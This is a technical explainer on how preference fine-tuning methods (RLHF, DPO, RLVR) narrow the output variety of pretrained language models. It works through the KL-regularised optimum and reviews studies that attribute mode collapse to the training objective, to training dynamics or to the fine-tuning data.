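# Which Behaviours of a Pretrained Language Model Survive Preference Fine-Tuning

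## What a mode is, how preference fine-tuning works, and four senses of survival

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a legal brief, a forum quarrel or a nursery rhyme because its training text included all of them. Developers then train the model further, on example responses and on judgements about which responses are better, until it behaves like a chat assistant. This further training, called post-training, makes the model much more useful but its output less varied. Researchers disagree about why the output becomes less varied and how much of the missing variety the model has actually lost.

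A model builds a response one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Pretraining adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability on the training text, as Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. This loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what a writer wrote. If writers split evenly between two ways of continuing a passage, the loss is lowest when the model gives them equal probability, so pretraining favours keeping both.

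A mode is a recognisable kind of response to which a model gives some share of its probability. It can be a style, a viewpoint, a persona (a character with its own traits and manner) or a way of solving a problem, and researchers choose how finely to divide modes. To use invented figures, a base model given the prompt "Write a short poem about the sea" might put 45% of its probability on rhymed verse, 30% on free verse and 5% on haiku. The other 20% might go to text that isn't a poem, such as the next question on a school worksheet, because a base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to follow instructions in them. After post-training, the same model might write rhymed verse 97% of the time and free verse 2%, with haiku making up most of the rest. Losing the non-poems is an improvement, but free verse was also a good answer. Its near-disappearance is an example of mode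 collapse, the concentration of output on one or a few modes when others would also be acceptable.

### How the training works

Most current preference fine-tuning methods derive from InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and fine-tuned the model in three steps.

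Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. Labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a small, deliberately chosen set of responses.

For the second step the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model on them, a network that gives any response a single score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

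P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), matters here. A gap of 0 means an even split, while A wins 73% of comparisons at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer A, not how much better they think it is. A kind of response that everybody finds very slightly worse ends up with a larger gap than one that divides opinion. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and the reward model had to combine their conflicting judgements into one number.

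The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raised the probability of responses that scored well. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its goal is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model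 is accurate, and it preserves diversity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring response.

A small calculation shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose that half of the reference model's sea poems rhyme, and that labellers prefer a rhymed poem to an unrhymed one in 62 comparisons out of 100, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If the model drops unrhymed poems entirely and changes nothing else, its average reward rises by 0.25 and the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07, which is less than the gain in reward. With β at 1, the penalty is about 0.69, which is more than the gain. So if β is low, a fairly mild preference can be enough to outweigh the penalty for dropping half of the model's repertoire.

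In practice, the RLHF penalty usually ties the model to its state after SFT, as in InstructGPT and in Rafailov and colleagues' account, though general descriptions often call it a tie to the base model. The penalty therefore protects only the modes that remain after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues added a more direct tie to the base model by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning, mainly to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this worked better than raising β.

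Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and worked out which reward would make a given model optimal. Apart from a constant that cancels in any comparison, the answer is β × log(π(response) / π_ref(response)). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on a stored set of pairs, where A is the preferred response and B the rejected one:

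loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. B may be a good response that was paired with a better one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check instead of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, describes a program that tests whether an answer is right, for instance against a known solution, and gives a fixed reward if it is and nothing if it is not. Two correct solutions therefore get the same reward, even if they reach the answer in different ways. The KL penalty is optional in RLVR. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, includes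 the penalty in its RLVR objective, but the reinforcement-learning stage of the Olmo 3 models has none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

Developers now commonly chain these methods. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. It also describes RL-Zero variants, which go straight from the base model to RLVR. Below, "preference fine-tuning" means training that makes preferred or higher-scoring responses more likely, by RLHF, DPO or another reward method.

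Preference fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining. OpenAI estimated that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggested thinking of it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This gives some reason to suspect that much of what disappears from the output is still somewhere in the network. It is only a suspicion, because a small amount of training can greatly change what a model writes.

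### What it means for a mode to survive

"Does free verse survive?" could mean any of four things, and researchers test them in different ways.

| Sense of survival | Free verse survives if … | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| By default | it appears regularly when the prompt names no form | Shares of default answers |
| In samples | it appears somewhere among many responses to the same prompt | Embedding distance, effective number of modes, pass@k |
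| On request | the model writes it when told to | Steering tests |
| Inside the model | the network still represents it, whatever it writes | Probes on internal activations |

In the invented example, free verse has fallen from 30% to 2%. It is nearly gone by default, since a user who asks once will almost certainly get rhymes. It still appears across many samples, with a 28% chance of at least one free-verse poem in 16 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Suppose the tuned model also writes free verse 90% of the time when the prompt asks for it, and its internal activations still separate rhymed from unrhymed text. The mode then fails the default test but passes the other three. A researcher who ran only the default test would report a loss, while one who ran only the steering test would report no loss.

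Default shares are the simplest thing to measure. Researchers sample many answers to a neutral prompt, sort them into kinds and count.

Whether a mode survives in samples depends on how many samples one takes, and its probability hardly ever reaches exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that, with a KL penalty and a reference model that gives every response some probability, the best model under the objective also gives every response some probability. But a poem that appears once in ten million samples is useless in practice, so it matters more how often a mode appears in a realistic number of samples. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature is a sampling setting that favours likely tokens when it is below 1, so their choice makes rare modes even rarer.

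To compare such samples, researchers commonly use an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between all pairs of responses is the embedding distance: 0 if they all mean the same, close to 1 if they are unrelated. The effective number of modes, also known as the Vendi score, starts from the same similarities. It arranges them in a matrix, divides by the number of responses, takes the eigenvalues λ and computes

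effective number of modes = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Sixteen identical responses give 1, and sixteen unrelated ones give 16. If eight are of one kind and eight of another, with no variation within each kind and no similarity between them, the result is 2 and the embedding distance is 0.53. With a fifteen-to-one split, the figures drop to 1.26 and 0.13. Both measures therefore rise only slightly when a minority mode survives. They also depend on which differences the embedding captures. An embedding tuned to meaning may place a rhymed and an unrhymed poem about the same grey waves very close together. The opposite error is to count different wording as different content. Karouzos and colleagues found tasks on which wording became more varied after post-training while embedding distance fell.

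Where a program can check answers there is a sturdier measure. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. From n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This tells a researcher whether the model can still reach a right answer. It does not tell how many routes to the answer remain, because a model with one reliable method can score perfectly.

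In a steering test, the researcher explicitly prompts the model to adopt a style, view or persona and scores how faithfully it does so, a property known as steerability. The result depends on the wording of the prompt, so a failure may mean either that the model has lost the mode or that the researcher has not found the prompt that elicits it.

To test for survival in the last sense, researchers record activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way to an output, and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe can identify from the activations whether a text is free verse, the network represents the distinction, though it may still be unable to write free verse well. Developers sometimes want a model to represent something without expressing it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a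 model should represent but not assert in half of its answers.

### How the question arose

Well before 2022, researchers who trained text generators to maximise a reward had seen the output become repetitive. Korbak and colleagues list cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and story generation. The issue reached a wider public through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published on 8 November 2022 by Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI sold through its API.

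When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer and each person must decide. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Humans are poor at picking random numbers, so the post also includes prompts in which the speaker merely reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model still favoured some numbers over others on these prompts.

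Two further observations suggested that extra confidence was not the whole explanation. Raising the temperature to 1.4 had little effect on the stock answer, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before that answer disappeared. When the author edited the reply about bugs halfway through, the model usually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

Prompting could recover some of the lost behaviour. Given a prompt formatted as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly flat spread of numbers, flatter than davinci's own. Most of the numbers from 0 to 100 were therefore missing by default but returned with the right prompt, although the same code worked much less well inside a chat. This example covers only three of the four senses of survival, because nobody probed the activations.

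The post's original title wrongly named RLHF as the cause. In a correction now at the top, the author says that several sources had pointed out that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF, and apologises for spreading the error. A footnote to OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT had already said that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* later explained the difference, citing OpenAI's documentation. Text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model.

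*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, compared both models and found no fixation on 97 in text-davinci-003, the one that was actually trained with RLHF. Over four number prompts, it found no consistent ordering of base, supervised and RLHF models by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over next tokens.

This is only weak evidence that RLHF is not to blame, because it rests on four prompts. Readers also pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline, since both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. The same flaw affects the original post's main comparisons. One reader objected that, in their experience, text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming poetry even when explicitly told not to, while text-davinci-002 switched forms easily. If so, the loss of unrhymed poetry would hold on request as well as by default.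 The same reader doubted the measure, because a model can have many equally likely next words and still end up in the same place every time. They proposed measuring the distance between embeddings of whole responses instead. The follow-up describes an earlier attempt at this with OpenAI's embeddings, abandoned because clearly similar responses came out far apart.

The 2022 reports still show that the behaviour exists, but they cannot settle its cause, because outsiders did not know what data or methods had produced the models. The supervised model may even have picked up its habits by learning to copy the outputs of RLHF-trained models, a possibility that the follow-up discusses but treats as doubtful. Olmo 3 is useful because separating the possible causes requires a model with published data and a saved copy from every stage of training.

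### Three accounts of the narrowing

One account is that maximising expected reward itself drives a model towards a single kind of response, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. A second account attributes the loss of variety to the data, because a model keeps whatever variety its example responses and preference pairs contain. Karouzos and colleagues support this with evidence that the same sequence of methods loses variety at different stages when the data differ. The third account is that post-training selects one persona, the helpful Assistant, as the default and leaves the others in the network, where a suitable prompt can still reach them. These accounts can all be partly true of the same model. For example, the objective might push a model towards one kind of poem and the data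 might determine that the poem rhymes, while the model can still write free verse when asked.

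## The view that the training objective itself narrows the model

The simplest version of this view concerns reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would hold even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They therefore treat this collapse to a single response as a flaw in the objective, separate from poor exploration and errors in the reward.

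Developers add the KL penalty partly to prevent this narrowing. The stronger version of the view is that the penalty often fails at the strengths developers use, so even a perfectly trained model would be narrow. We can check much of this claim with algebra, because the penalised objective has an exact solution.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write π_ref(y) for the probability of a response y under the reference model, and call it the base share of y. The objective is

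Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit inside one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

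The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best model. It takes each response's base share, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The same rule applies to a whole mode if all its responses earn the same reward. If their rewards vary, the mode's base share is multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over its responses. When β is small, the highest-reward responses dominate that average, so a mode with mostly mediocre responses and a few excellent ones can gain share relative to a mode of steady quality.

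Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty keeps the tuned model fluent and varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* but conclude that the objective itself narrows the model.

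### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

Their first point is that the ratio of two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

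Their second point is that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is, because the exponent is zero. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, even with a weaker penalty.

An invented example shows both effects. Modes A, B and C have base shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. Mode A earns a reward of 1.0, while B and C each earn 1.2.

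| | A | B | C | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.1 |
| β = 1 | 66% | 29% | 6% | 2.2 |
| β = 0.1 | 24% | 63% | 13% | 2.4 |
| β = 0.01 | about 1 in 200 million | 83% | 17% | 1.6 |

(The last column treats the three modes as entirely unlike one another and ignores variation within each.)

At β = 0.01, mode A has almost disappeared, though it scored only slightly worse than the others. B leads C by five to one in every row. Variety rises before it falls, which is slightly surprising on this view. Moderate reward training favours B and C, which the reference model underused, so the output becomes more even. The objective therefore does not narrow every model at every β, and it narrows a model most quickly when the reward favours what the model already does most.

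A rarer response with a higher reward overtakes a more common one when β drops below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their base-model probabilities. For A and C, this threshold is about 0.076. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. They predicted that two peaks with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 would swap places at β ≈ 0.132, and the peaks swapped between 0.15 and 0.10.

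They count a target as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. A model can therefore count as mode-collapsed for keeping the reference model's uneven ratio between responses, even though training has removed no behaviour. Only the exponential gap causes behaviours to be lost. The fixed ratio between equally rewarded responses means that training doesn't make their probabilities more even than they were in the reference model.

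### How a narrow majority becomes near-unanimity

In RLHF the rewards come from human comparisons, so the formula also describes what happens when people disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a share p of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the ratio gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They give the example of a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. Suppose the reference model uses the two methods equally often. Training raises the preference odds of 1.5 to 1 to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 they become 58 to 1, and the fine-tuned model uses classical constructions 98% of the time.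 If only coordinates can solve the problem, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of 16 attempts will use them.

If 80% of raters prefer one answer, a model trained with the same β gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a 51 to 49 split among raters produces a model that gives the majority answer 98% of the time.

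Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With no KL penalty, the model would always give the answer that the majority prefers, even if the majority were only 51%. They also point out that the KL penalty passes on the reference model's biases. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, but the reference model gives A only 20% of the time. At β = 1, which does not sharpen preferences, the optimal model gives A 27% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A 94% of the time. Neither figure is near 60%, even with a perfect reward model.

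How much this matters depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which opinion is split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% between four policies. A model that almost always names the leading policy hides a real division of opinion. But raters also disagree because they are careless or tired. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the dialogue dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and the researchers note that much of this is probably noise. When disagreement is noise, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes random errors.

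Both teams changed the objective to see whether the sharpening would go away. A KL penalty combines an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out output, with a penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference model. The standard objective weights both terms by β. Slocum and colleagues gave the entropy bonus its own weight, α. The exponent on human preferences then becomes 1/α, and developers can set it without weakening the tie to the reference model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with their version. The DPO model's stories repeatedly featured a doctor called Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature produced other names but also strings of non-words, while the modified objective gave more varied stories with much less damage to the text. In theory, setting α = 1 should reproduce the raters' split, apart from the reference model's influence. In practice, quality fell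 as α grew large, and a value between the standard setting and 1 worked best.

Xiao and colleagues derived the regulariser that would make the model match the reward model's preferences exactly, which is an entropy bonus. To make it usable, they restricted it to natural-sounding text. The mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These experiments support the view, since the mismatch shrank when only the regulariser changed, but more than half of it remained.

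### Why a forward KL penalty does not cure the problem

The standard penalty is reverse KL, which averages over the responses that the tuned model generates, so a mode that the model has stopped generating drops out of the average. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, and becomes infinite if the tuned model gives any of them zero probability. Researchers therefore often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", and switching to forward KL seems an easy way to prevent the loss of modes.

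According to GX-Chen and colleagues, these labels apply to models that are too simple to fit their target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will sit on one peak under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL. A flexible model can match both peaks under either. What then matters is the shape of the target, and with a forward KL penalty the optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

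where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards again get equal multipliers, so in the three-mode example B still leads C by five to one at every β.

With a forward penalty, Mode A's share is 29% instead of 24% at β = 0.1, and about 3% instead of one part in 200 million at β = 0.01. As β falls, the share now shrinks roughly in proportion to it rather than exponentially. A forward penalty therefore helps modes that score slightly lower, though they still become rare at small β. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that replacing KL with other measures from the same broad family does not remove the bias they describe.

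Other researchers think the direction of the divergence matters much more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused on reverse KL and so overlooked alternatives that could stop pass@k from falling in RLVR. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL reinforces the first good solution found in training, and proposes a method that approximates forward KL minimisation by building a target distribution from the rewards of sampled responses and fitting the model to it. This objective differs from a forward KL penalty for leaving the reference model, so the method's success would not contradict the algebra above. If a network could match its target exactly, minimising the KL divergence in either direction would produce the same distribution. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far real networks and training fall short of the optimum.

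### What happens with no penalty

Some developers drop the penalty altogether. If several responses then tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, and the result depends on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* works out that path for a simplified learner that picks one of several outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities, p_i and p_j, changes at the rate

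d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, an outcome that is already common gets a larger push.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer half the time, another correct answer a quarter of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.75 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.25. Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.125 for the more common correct answer and 0.0625 for the rarer one. The gap between them therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward.

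The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable, but for equally rewarded answers it may be slow, because the advantages shrink towards zero as wrong answers become rare. The equation also covers only expected reward. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and this pull balances that of the reward at the optimum derived earlier.

As a remedy, the paper divides each reward by how often its outcome appears among the responses sampled for the same prompt, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. The researchers added this to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt. In a small grid world, two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time. The modified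 version kept visiting both at similar rates.

They then trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known set of valid answers, and measured what fraction of those answers the models produced. Ordinary GRPO recovered 16% on causal inference, 32% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and 10% on Boolean puzzles about genetics. GRPO with rescaled rewards recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. Both versions had the same reward, sampling budget and KL penalty. This is some of the best experimental evidence that the learning signal itself suppresses valid answers, because the training data was the same.

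The remedy requires a way to tell when two responses amount to the same outcome, which is easy for a puzzle with a finite answer set but hard for an essay. The remedy is also sensitive to its settings. Recovery on the causal puzzles ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on how many responses each group contained and how tightly the researchers capped the correction.

### What right-or-wrong rewards imply

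Ties are normal in RLVR because every correct answer earns the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the optimum of the penalised objective then multiplies every correct answer's base share by the same factor, exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers. Of all the models that are always right, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence.

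If the reference model is right a fraction c of the time, the optimum is right a fraction

c exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c exp(1/β))

of the time. To reach 90% accuracy, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23 and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. The same β can therefore be a strong or a weak constraint, depending on the model and the problem.

On this analysis, ideal RLVR would remove mistakes without changing the variety of correct answers. It would also raise the chance of success on every problem the reference model sometimes solves, so pass@k could not fall. But Dymetman cites studies in which coverage after RLVR drops below the base model's, which the formula cannot explain.

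He argues that the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. To match it, the network would have to adjust its probabilities at every branching point in a text so that all correct answers keep their relative probabilities. To produce one memorised correct answer, it only has to make the next token of that answer likely at each step. When β is small, accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference model, and the most accurate model the network can represent may be one that repeats a few safe answers.

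This happens in a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. Dymetman trained a restricted model whose last symbol could depend only on the middle one, so it could not directly match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, this model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and the other six correct sequences, which make up about half of the filtered model's output, almost disappeared. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of the three repeating sequences.

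Dymetman stresses that the restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered one. But the version that comes closest in forward KL is right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model's 35%. So within this restricted family, much of the lost variety had to be given up to reach near-perfect accuracy. It is also unclear how well the example transfers to large language models. They have access to every earlier token, so they don't have this particular limitation, although Dymetman cites proofs that some filtered distributions can't be represented by any standard token-by-token model. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

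Another result may matter more for large models. When Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, training at a small β still collapsed. The steep early gain in accuracy pushed the model towards a single answer before it got near the optimum. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. The path training takes can therefore remove variety that the objective would have kept.

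### A reward correction as a test

If the target is too narrow, developers can design a wider one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. The algorithm picks the good response with the highest base share as an anchor, z, and replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

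The bonus is larger for responses that the reference model rarely writes, just enough to cancel their lower base share. At the new optimum, all responses that meet the threshold are equally likely, even if they differ in quality. In the three-mode example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.2, B is the anchor, C's reward rises to about 1.36, and B and C get 42% each. With a threshold of 1.0, all three modes would get a third.

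In their cleanest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned full reward. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Many MARA runs gave the two answers nearly equally often with no loss of accuracy.

This shows that changing the reward can preserve variety, but it fits poorly with the claim that the optimum causes the narrowing. With exactly equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's split between 1 and 2 at every β, so it doesn't explain why a run would settle on 2, the less likely answer. Those runs fit the self-reinforcing dynamics described above better than they fit the formula, and MARA may work partly because its bonus for rare answers counteracts those dynamics during training.

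Results on less artificial tasks were weaker. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model, then drew ten responses to each of a set of creative questions. The base model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer on average, and models trained with two standard algorithms gave 3.9 and 4.0. MARA gave 4.1 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. It scored higher than the standard algorithms on a held-out reward model and used more varied wording. By embedding distance, though, it was no more diverse than they were, and all the tuned models were less diverse than the base model. Standard training had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little of that variety to restore.

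They also applied MARA to models that propose drug molecules. It yielded roughly 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, but did not clearly improve broader measures of chemical diversity.

### The main objection

The best argument against this view comes from the same algebra. An ideal optimum keeps equally rewarded modes in their original proportions, however small β is. If rhymed and free verse earn the same reward and free verse still disappears, the cause must be something other than the objective, such as the limits of the network, the path of training or an earlier stage like SFT. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that no response's probability falls to exactly zero is a weak defence at small β, because a mode can still be left with a probability of one in 200 million.

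This objection is strongest for RLVR, where the reward produces ties by design, and weaker for RLHF, where a learned reward model rarely gives two kinds of response exactly the same score. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.046 turns an even split between them into 99 to 1. That gap corresponds to raters choosing one kind 51.1% of the time, a preference too small to notice and one that an imperfect reward model could easily produce by accident. So in RLHF, the objective can remove modes that people consider equally good.

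The formula also describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion, and developers usually stop long before that. Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as an apparent way to limit the bias, but object that the target stays biased however early training stops. That is true, but the enormous ratios at β = 0.001 describe the target, so they don't predict what a released model will do. To predict that, we would also need to know how far training had moved the model.

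Finally, when the reward gap between two poems is zero, the exponential factor is 1 whatever β is, so the objective leaves their relative probability unchanged. At the optimum, the objective can turn a slight preference for rhyme into a near-total one, but that preference has to come from the people who compared the poems and from the poems they had to choose between.

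## The view that the training data decide what is lost

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and no KL penalty, yet it can narrow a model severely. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the example responses. If 97% of the example sea poems rhyme, a perfectly trained model will rhyme 97% of the time, whatever the base model did. Preference pairs can narrow the model further, because the labellers' tastes become rewards. On this view, supervised fine-tuning and DPO have no fixed effect on variety, and what a model loses depends on the fine-tuning data.

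If the training data decide what is lost, that would explain why earlier studies attribute lost diversity to different stages. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next tokens and of whole responses. Karouzos and colleagues cite that study as attributing losses in creative tasks to the reward step, and one by Peeperkorn and colleagues as finding that diversity in storytelling drops most steeply at DPO. For reasoning, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attribute the loss to SFT, during which pass@k fell quickly while first-attempt accuracy rose. Later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. A study of a single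 pipeline can't separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its data, because each stage uses its own dataset.

### The same methods with different data

The Olmo 3 developers released parallel training runs that partly allow such a separation. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lineages, and six RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lineages went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

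QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the roughly 2.3 million responses used for Think's SFT stage. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning.

The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions, with 500 prompts for most tasks. They removed Think's reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a share of the base model's distance.

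| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss happened at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. The methods alone can't explain this difference, since both lineages used the same ones. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to the similarity of responses from only two teachers, which left little variety for DPO to remove. They therefore attribute the contrast between 4% and 23% more to each model's state before DPO than to the preference pairs.

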